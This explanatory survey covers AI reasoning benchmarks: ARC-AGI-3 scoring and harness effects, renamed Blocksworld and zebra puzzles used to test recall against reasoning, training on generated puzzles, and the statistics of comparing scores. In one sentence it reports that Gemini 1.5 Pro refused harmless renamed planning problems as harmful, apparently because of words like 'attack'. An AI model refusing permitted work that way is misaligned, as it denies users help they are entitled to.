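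There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 computes its score

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

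A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model that does not finish the level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking or tool use.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck receives (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. Very fast play on one level can offset slow play on another, but the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

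A total score is therefore not the percentage of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing 62.7% of the games perfectly and failing the rest completely.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished by how many actions they took, and used the count of someone near the middle, such as the third of five. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed all its levels.

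The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical person might score lower, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. The baseline is still a demanding standard for a model, which also plays each game for the first time.

To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only 4%, so the foundation considers the loss negligible. The loss could be larger for a model that learns slowly but well, because it also misses the later levels, which count for more.

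### From below 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, although it solved 245 of 360 competition tasks in passive planning. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

The largest improvement came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses, the software that sends a model each new grid and determines what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

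Later models show the same pattern. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

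The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which also lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon but doesn't name the harness. The page's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter scores, so the Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon figures probably come from Provider Adapter runs too. The harness also affects the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 leads with the Provider Adapter.

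### Model or harness?

The foundation originally refused to use any harness for official scores, because a specialist can build a game's solution into the harness, which can make scores misleading. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model remained at 0% on another.

The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategy for the games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every move. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long conversations were compressed.

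Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two runs used different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the headline overstates the harness's role. With the same Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and that improvement must come largely from the model. The two settings alone can't explain the rest either, because tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, and tripling the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the easier public games gives only 40%.

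In Constantin's figures, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". At that setting there would be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of earlier moves and their results. A human player has such a record in memory. The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide what will matter later and write it down, which is a useful skill, but a different one from finding out the rules.

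The adapter runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run, because a model that retains more information makes fewer wasted moves. If the 99.9% run covered each of the 55 games once, it cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $20 for each game they solved.

Other systems reached high scores by giving models better ways to record what they had learned. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. The 99% is their score on the public games, which the foundation doesn't accept as a measure of progress. They also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

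*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a smaller system can do well. Frieder's entry for the 2026 competition ran on a single graphics card without internet access. It used a downloadable Alibaba model that tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The entry's best run scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning team's final score was 72.56%.

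### Are models still weak at active reasoning?

The 2025 view is no longer true in general of the best systems. Astra had to work out the rules and goal of each game by acting, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it described the games in its own compact shorthand, with logical rules for what each control did. Astra clearly used feedback much better than GPT-4o had in AR-Bench's number game.

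Many smaller models still show a large gap between passive and active tasks. The results page lists both kinds of score for the same models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (passive) | ARC-AGI-3 (active) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

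Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, does nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the passive test but almost fails the active one. But the two columns use different scales. ARC-AGI-3 squares the efficiency ratio, so a model that finished every level with five times as many actions as the baseline would score 4%. Some of the smaller models may also have run without an adapter. Frieder's result suggests that a better way of keeping notes would close part of the gap.

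It is less certain how far the new ability extends beyond games. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he thinks the key open question is how robust its models of the world are, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks, where no program can check the result.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test much of what makes it hard to get information from people. The player chooses among a few keys and clicks, while a detective or a doctor has to think of a question and word it so the other person understands. The QuestBench, MTR-Bench and TurtleSoup-Bench papers don't show how well current systems do this, because they predate the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

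The games also never give a false reply. If a key moves a block to the left, the player sees it move. But a witness can lie, misremember or misunderstand the question, so a sensible questioner will check an important answer by asking again or asking someone else. ARC-AGI-3's scoring would penalise such checks as wasted actions. Even "Find the Impostors" depends on correct replies. If the monitor were occasionally wrong, the two queries about players 1, 2, 5 and 6 would no longer prove anything about player 2. A version with a known error rate would be easy to build and would test whether a model can decide which answers need checking.

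## Do high scores show reasoning or familiarity with the puzzles?

The best recent planning scores can't come from remembered solutions alone, because the same models also solve new problems in which random strings replace every name. It is harder to rule out training on similar puzzles, because several published training sets contain generated zebra puzzles or Blocksworld problems. A model trained on these can do well on new ones without getting better at anything else. All the tests discussed here measure passive reasoning.

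### What new instances rule out

A model's score can rise in three ways even if the model has no general ability to reason. The simplest is contamination, where the test problems appeared in the training data. Generating new problems largely prevents this if enough different ones exist. Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, which gives 156 possible pairs of different start and goal arrangements, so a "new" three-block problem may well have appeared before. Large zebra puzzles almost never repeat by chance.

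The model may also know the type of puzzle. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) notes that Blocksworld often appears in PDDL tutorials, and suggests this as a reason why LLM+P did well in Blocksworld but much worse in Logistics. In LLM+P, a language model writes the PDDL and a classical planner does the search. Using new instances doesn't remove this kind of knowledge, since a model that knows a general method for Blocksworld, such as moving every block to the table and rebuilding, can apply it to them too.

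Finally, the developer may have trained the model on the output of the same generator or a similar one. Testing on new instances doesn't rule this out either, and the effect on scores can be large. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a very small Alibaba model, on 40,000 problems with their plans from ten planning domains, including Blocksworld. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but solved none of 500 problems from two other domains. The first result alone could be mistaken for a general ability to plan.

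*The Bicameral Model* reports separate results for new puzzles from the program that generated its training data and for ZebraLogic, whose puzzles come from a different generator. The training program generated 10,000 zebra puzzles for each of 40 rounds, and the first test uses 1,000 new ones. Both tests consist of zebra puzzles, so neither shows transfer to a different kind of problem.

### A Blocksworld problem under other names

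Researchers obfuscate problems to hide what type of puzzle they are. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) print the prompts for one Blocksworld problem before and after renaming. The table shows a shortened version of the problem.

| | Ordinary Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | C craves A |
| | A and B are on the table | Planet A, planet B |
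| | B and C are clear | Province B, province C |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | A is on C, and B is on A | A craves C, and B craves A |
| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Step 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Step 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Step 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| Step 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Step 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The renamed prompt still contains all the rules. "Feast C from A" is legal if C craves A, C is "province" and there is "harmony". Afterwards C has the property "pain", A is "province", and the three conditions no longer hold. A solver can track these facts without realising that craving means being on top.

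The new names can also be misleading. "Overcome A from C" puts A on C, but the word "from" suggests that A moves away. However, the prompt still calls the objects blocks, which is a clue that the puzzle is based on Blocksworld.

### Results in 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues gave ordinary language models 600 renamed problems in 2024, and none of the models solved even 5%. GPT-4 did best, solving 26 (4.3%) when the prompt included a solved example. Without an example, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the original problems but only 5 (0.8%) of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, probably because the problems contained words such as "attack".

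The researchers then told GPT-4 what the new names meant, so it could have translated the problem into ordinary Blocksworld, solved it and translated the plan back. Doing this reliably would have brought it close to its ordinary score of about 35%, but it reached only 10%. GPT-4 therefore failed to combine translating and solving, which it could do separately, as well as having difficulty with the unfamiliar vocabulary.

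o1-preview solved 52.8% of the renamed problems. The smaller o1-mini solved 19.1%, although it had done slightly worse than Llama 3.1 405B on the ordinary ones. Writing a long chain of reasoning evidently helped both models to work with unfamiliar names. o1-preview took about twice as long per problem as it had with the ordinary names.

Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have trained on its vocabulary. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, and the score fell 15 points to 37.3%. But they also changed the prompt from English to PDDL, so the drop could come from the new names, the new format or the loss of vocabulary that the model had already seen. With random strings, o1-preview also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it had never done with the ordinary names.

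Ordinary models have since improved too. In tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 18% of 300 renamed four-block problems when it reasoned step by step, compared with 92% when the problems used their original names.

### Random names in competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in their 360 new competition tasks with random strings. The number of tasks solved fell only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1. Gemini's 231 was close to the 234 solved by the best classical planner, which doesn't depend on names.

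In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from its structure of a grid with objects to push.

| Domain | Recognised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
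| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Subtotal | | 104 | 97 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |
| Subtotal | | 141 | 134 |

The net loss was seven tasks in each group, so recognising a domain gave no clear advantage. The model solved four more Transport tasks with random names than without them, but a single difference like this means little because the model had only one attempt per task.

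These results address most of the concern that Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on recall, because it could not use remembered plans or familiar names. In Blocksworld or Sokoban, it could still have recognised the domain and applied a procedure it knew. That doesn't explain its results well in Childsnack or Spanner, where nothing in its reasoning suggested that it knew which domain it was solving. It probably worked out a method from the rules there.

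A model may still respond to a familiar structure without mentioning it in its reasoning. Google may also have trained Gemini on renamed planning problems, since renaming is a well-known technique. If so, the model would still be able to plan from unfamiliar rules, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on.

The other models depended more on names. Renaming reduced the number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved from 38 to 34 in Spanner and from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

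### Does a lower score prove recall?

Scores may drop after renaming because the model can no longer recall something familiar, or because the new text is harder to work with.

Debnath and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation for high scores. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with all the names replaced. It always offered a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or illegal actions.

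But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each replaced name makes the text harder to read and the puzzle harder to recognise. The tight limit on output tokens may also have contributed, since renamed problems take more tokens to solve. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, renaming increased the average length of GPT-4.1's answers from 556 tokens to 3,837.

Kharlapenko and colleagues provide better evidence by giving QwQ-32B the same four-block problems with 20 different sets of replacement names. The table shows some of the results.

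| Replacement names | Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| Dark mystical words | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Standard Mystery Blocksworld | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| Invented words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Legal terms | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| Gardening terms | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
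| Opposites | open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

QwQ-32B solved 96% of the problems with the ordinary Blocksworld names, 48% with mystical words and 5% with gardening terms. Gardening terms hide Blocksworld no better than mystical words do, so failing to recognize Blocksworld can't explain the gap between those last two scores. The gardening terms fit together into a familiar process, and their usual meanings probably misled the model. A low score on misleading names can therefore understate a model's ability to plan.

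The high score for random strings has a different cause. QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld and solved it with about 2,000 reasoning tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. But the model could have recognised the problem by knowing only ordinary Blocksworld, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done. Random strings also look like a disguise, which might prompt a model to look for a familiar puzzle.

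The researchers also examined QwQ-32B's internal representations. As the model worked on a renamed problem, its representation of "attack" became more similar to its representations of the other names for picking up a block. The researchers then took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them into an early stage of new attempts. In the settings where this helped significantly, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 points. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model gradually learned from the rules what each action does.

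Related work also shows that the choice of names matters. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models predicted the state of a game several steps ahead with the terms in its rules renamed. Their scores fell only slightly, and random strings lowered them less than any other replacement, including neutral labels such as "term1" and "term2". In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), models wrote programs to solve planning problems and sometimes did better when the problem contained `(p2 o1 o3)` instead of `(at dog kitchen)`.

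GPT-4o seems to have relied more on meaningful names. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) compares original planning domains with "costumed" and anonymous versions, and concludes that GPT-4o could reason about strategies instead of repeating known solutions, but only if the domain kept some connection to the real world.

Unusual names often take up several tokens each, which might make them harder for a model to process. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested this possibility on programs whose usual symbols had been replaced with unfamiliar ones. Using one-token replacements didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 8.4% to 7.0%.

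People find obfuscated text harder too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites research in which disguised program code made human readers switch from quick, intuitive reading to slow, deliberate reasoning. That switch doesn't show that the readers had only memorised programs before. Likewise, a model's failure on renamed problems is evidence of recall only if the model succeeds on new, equally difficult problems with familiar names.

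### Two famous zebra puzzles under new names

*Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Its benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, starts with two five-house puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein", whose solutions are on many websites. Each has 19 variants with the same logical structure. One variant only rewords the clues, while others replace from one to all five categories, for instance drinks with hobbies. The rest keep the categories but change the items, so that "yellow" becomes "azure". The benchmark also includes 4,250 new puzzles.

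The GPT-4o models filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. When all five categories or all the items were new, they got only about 20% of the cells right, no better than random guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two new categories, but its accuracy fell with more.

Harder wording can't easily explain this collapse, because "azure" is an ordinary word and hobbies are as familiar as drinks. Downloadable models such as Llama also did about as well on the renamed famous puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size, so renaming seems to have removed an advantage rather than added a difficulty. This comparison doesn't cover the GPT-4o models or DeepSeek-R1, which Beyer and Reed did not run on the new puzzles.

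In the partly renamed puzzles that Beyer and Reed examined, DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes only in the renamed rows, not in those that kept their original items. It probably remembered part of the published solution and had to work out the rest.

Most models did better on the reworded Zebra puzzle than on the original text, which doesn't fit the idea that they had memorized the puzzle word for word. Beyer and Reed suggest that the original's many passive sentences made it harder to follow.

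Mystery-Zebra therefore shows that some models knew the answers to two famous puzzles, but not that they recalled answers on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles start from random grids. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with the renamed versions is also consistent with its low score on ZebraLogic's X-Large puzzles, which include five-by-five grids. Models that now solve most X-Large puzzles would probably solve the renamed famous puzzles too, but Beyer and Reed's tests predate them.

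### Generated puzzles as training material

The properties that make zebra puzzles useful for testing also suit reinforcement learning, and several research groups have trained models on them since 2025.

Three projects from 2025 include zebra puzzles in their training data. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues built GURU, a training set of 92,000 problems in six fields. They generated 5,700 zebra puzzles for it before filtering. *LogicPuzzleRL* uses seven types of generated puzzle to train models for mathematics. *SynLogic*, by Liu, Fan and colleagues with the Chinese AI company MiniMax, trains models on 35 logic tasks.

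Such puzzles can also enter training earlier. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes puzzles about who lives on which floor and compares them to zebra puzzles. The researchers added worked solutions to the training text before reinforcement learning began, then introduced new combinations of the same reasoning steps.

SynLogic's training data may include test puzzles from ZebraLogic. SynLogic generated the data for 33 tasks but took its zebra puzzles from an existing source, for which it cites ZebraLogic. It also states that ZebraLogic offers no training data, so the borrowed puzzles may include test instances. SynLogic reports finding no identical problems in its generated data and the benchmarks, but the zebra puzzles were not part of the generated data. Anyone who tests a SynLogic-trained model on ZebraLogic should first check for overlap.

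Training on zebra puzzles can greatly improve a model's scores on them. Cheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on GURU, which includes zebra puzzles, and tested it on newly generated puzzles instead of ZebraLogic's test set. It scored 45.2%, while two models that started from the same base model but trained mainly on mathematics scored 0.5% and 1.2%.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning. The marking gave partial credit, and even a randomly filled grid would usually have some correct cells. Scores near zero therefore suggest that the other models mostly failed to answer in a format the marking program could read. A model that practises on a puzzle type learns the answer format along with the reasoning, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributed.

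### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Cheng and colleagues also trained separate models on 3,000 problems from each field. Training in other fields improved results in mathematics, programming and science, but hardly helped with logic puzzles, which models had to train on directly. They think models already know much about mathematics and programming from pre-training, so almost any reasoning practice helps them use it. If so, a large gain on zebra puzzles reflects a new skill, but possibly a narrow one.

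SynLogic tests transfer in the other direction more directly. Liu and colleagues trained two models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and programming and the other on mathematics, programming and SynLogic data.

| Test | Mathematics and programming | With SynLogic added |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench (logic and rule-based puzzles) | 58.6% | 65.0% |
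| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |

The large gains are on the two tests closest to the training material. Liu and colleagues took some of SynLogic's task types from these benchmarks, so part of the improvement comes from practice on familiar kinds of puzzle. The other gains, of between one and two and a half points, could be real or due to chance. Zebra puzzles were only one of 35 tasks, so their contribution is unknown.

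Training on SynLogic alone seemed to help much more with mathematics. It raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on the MATH 500 benchmark from 64.6% to 71.8%. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 76.4%. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer questions properly, which almost any further training would teach.

Some evidence suggests that training on one type of puzzle helps models solve others. *PuzzleClone* (2025) reports that models trained on its generated puzzles also beat Alibaba's standard model on a separate collection based on SynLogic's tasks. As noted earlier, training on artificial logic problems raised Qwen3-4B's ZebraLogic score by about ten points.

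For planning, the results depend on how much the test problems differ from the training problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* trained a model on 3,035 Blocksworld problems that needed at most 16 steps and tested it on 2,740 others, some of which needed up to 42. Adding failed attempts to the correct solutions in the training data raised the share of problems solved by 13 percentage points. This shows that a model can apply what it learned to longer plans, but both sets of problems came from PlanBench's generator. Belcamino and colleagues' model failed completely when the domain changed, and rewarding it for plans that passed the validator didn't help.

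*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* trains a model to propose a solution, score it and revise it. This training produced a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld and also improved results on logical inference, trip planning and calendar scheduling. The skills it teaches are useful in many tasks, which may be why it transferred better than Belcamino and colleagues' training on finished plans.

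## When can two scores be compared?

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable if both models attempted the same instances under the same conditions, the testers marked the answers in the same way, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these requirements. Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared as numbers, but it can be useful to check whether the same models rank in the same order on each.

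### Prompts and attempts

A solved example in the prompt can change which model comes first. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave ten ordinary language models PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems both with and without an example. The table shows the share of problems that six of these models each solved.

| Model | One example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.1% | 59.3% |
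| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 11.3% | 0.5% |

Llama 3.1 405B solved 284 problems with the example and 376 without it. It had the highest score without the example but came third with it, behind both Claude models. Eight of the ten models did better without the example, while Gemini 1 Pro produced almost no valid plans without it. The reasoning model o1-preview also did better without an example on the renamed Mystery Blocksworld problems, solving 317 compared with 247 with one.

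These effects are probably smaller for recent models. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports that instructions and examples made the models of December 2023 more accurate. Telling later models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, to reason step by step made much less difference, presumably because they already do so.

The number of attempts also matters. On ZebraLogic, Lin and colleagues ran most models once with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. o1 did not offer this setting, so they ran it three times and took the best result. If they took the best of three total scores, o1 gained little. For a model that solves 81% of 1,000 puzzles, chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of at most

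√(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the advantage would be about one point, almost half of o1's 2.3-point lead over DeepSeek-R1. The advantage could be much larger if a puzzle counted as solved whenever any of the three attempts was right. A puzzle that a model solves half the time would then count as solved 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 87.5% of the time.

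### Output limits

Skaisgiris and colleagues limited answers on ZebraLogic to 4,096 tokens. With this limit, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B solved 70.9% of the puzzles and the thinking version only 35.5%. They raised the limit to 30,720 tokens for ZebraExtreme, their harder set. The table compares the two sets for models that translated the clues for an external solver.

| Model, with solver | ZebraLogic, up to 4,096 tokens | ZebraExtreme, up to 30,720 tokens |
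|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 95.0% | 46.75% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 39.4% | 60.25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.7% | 84.75% |

The thinking version scored higher on the harder puzzles than on the easier ones, and went from 56 points behind the instruct version to more than 13 points ahead. gpt-oss-20b solved only 33.5% of ZebraLogic's X-Large puzzles but 94% of those in ZebraExtreme's smaller size group, which starts where X-Large ends. The token limit is the only plausible explanation. The ZebraLogic scores for these two models therefore depend mainly on how briefly they write.

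The paper's main text states that the 4,096-token limit on ZebraLogic applied to every method, but an appendix states that it applied only to models working without a solver. The low scores of the solver-assisted thinking model suggest that the main text is correct.

### Outside help

Skaisgiris and colleagues report a record 97.9% on ZebraLogic. They compare this with 91.7% for o3-mini, which topped the official leaderboard. o3-mini had to understand the clues and find the grid by itself, whereas Devstral Small 2, a model from the French company Mistral, only translated the clues for a solver, which then found the grid. A parsing error left Devstral without a score for working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the solver helped it.

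Another model working alone, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, already had a higher self-reported score than the leaderboard entry, at 97.3%. If that figure is right, the solver-assisted record is ahead by only six puzzles in 1,000.

A solver is still a good choice for someone who only wants the answer. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning*, small models with the Z3 solver scored close to perfect, while DeepSeek scored lower and used about five times as much computation.

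### Zero out of 35

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest type of model, solved none of 35 small ZebraLogic puzzles, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step. The puzzles had two or three houses and three or four attributes. The paper does not give the version of Claude Haiku.

This result is almost certainly not a measure of reasoning. Twenty-nine of the 35 puzzles belong to ZebraLogic's Small group, of which the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B solved 39.4% in Lin and colleagues' tests. A model with that success rate would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing all 29. Even random guessing should have solved one or two of the 35, because a puzzle with two houses and three attributes has only eight possible grids:

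9 × 1/8 + 9 × 1/16 + 11 × 1/216 + 6 × 1/1,296 ≈ 1.7

The more likely cause is the program that read the answers. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge such a fault in another of their tests, where the larger Claude Sonnet also scored 0% because the program was written for Haiku's short answers and missed Sonnet's longer ones. The same fault could explain why Haiku scored lower on their own puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning (0 of 14) than when it answered directly (2 of 14).

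Usmanova and colleagues also don't make clear which puzzles they used. They write both that they used all 160 ZebraLogic puzzles of the four sizes and that they took a sample. They then excluded puzzles whose clues their program couldn't read or for which it found more than one solution. Every ZebraLogic puzzle has exactly one solution, so finding several suggests that the program had misread or lost a clue.

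With their own method, the same model solved 34 of 35 puzzles (97%). The model proposed one fact at a time, and a program checked it, filled in whatever followed from it and hinted at what to work out next. In the published sample run, two hints gave away the answer by leaving only one possible value. The 97% is a score for the model and the program together, and comparing it with 0% greatly exaggerates what the program added.

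### Sampling error

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which instances happen to be in the test. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* randomly generated instances, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is largest near a score of 50%.

| Instances | Example | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All of ZebraLogic | ±3.1 points |
| 600 | PlanBench's main Blocksworld set | ±4.0 points |
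| 200 | ZebraLogic's X-Large group | ±6.9 points |
| 100 | One AR-Bench task | ±9.8 points |
| 40 | One puzzle size in ZebraLogic | ±15.5 points |

The formula fails at the extremes, where it would give a score of 0% no margin of error. Usmanova and colleagues use a better method, the Wilson interval, which puts the upper limit for 0 out of 35 at 10%.

The difference between two scores has a larger margin of error than either score, because both can vary. In AR-Bench's detective cases, GPT-4o-mini scored 62% and GPT-4o scored 54%. With 100 cases each, the margin of error for the difference is about ±14 points, so the results don't show which model is better at solving these cases.

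When two models take the same test, a more precise comparison is possible. Puzzles that both models solve or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only those that exactly one of them solves matter. If *b* is the number that only the first model solves and *c* the number that only the second solves, the difference is statistically significant when

|*b* − *c*| / √(*b* + *c*) > 1.96

o1 solved 23 more ZebraLogic puzzles than DeepSeek-R1. That lead is significant if exactly one of the two models solved 137 puzzles or fewer, but not if the number was higher. The published totals don't reveal it. Researchers who release the result for each instance make this calculation possible.

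These margins cover only the chance variation in which instances were drawn. Scores can also vary between training runs. *The Bicameral Model* trained a small model to work with Z3 five times, changing only the random starting point, and tested each version on 40 ZebraLogic puzzles with three houses and six attributes. The average score was 56%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Chance on 40 puzzles would produce a standard deviation of at most 7.8 points, so most of the variation came from the training.

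### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by six Apple researchers, started a dispute in June 2025 about unsuitable instances, output limits and marking. Newspapers reported the study as a warning about the limits of AI reasoning. The researchers gave language models four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. All four test passive reasoning, because the prompt contains the rules and the starting position.

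| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Depends on *n* and the size of the boat |
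| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks using three stacks | Roughly proportional to *n* |

To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, a player must first move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way and then put them back on top afterwards. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves needed for *n* disks, then *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Answers could be up to 64,000 tokens long, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

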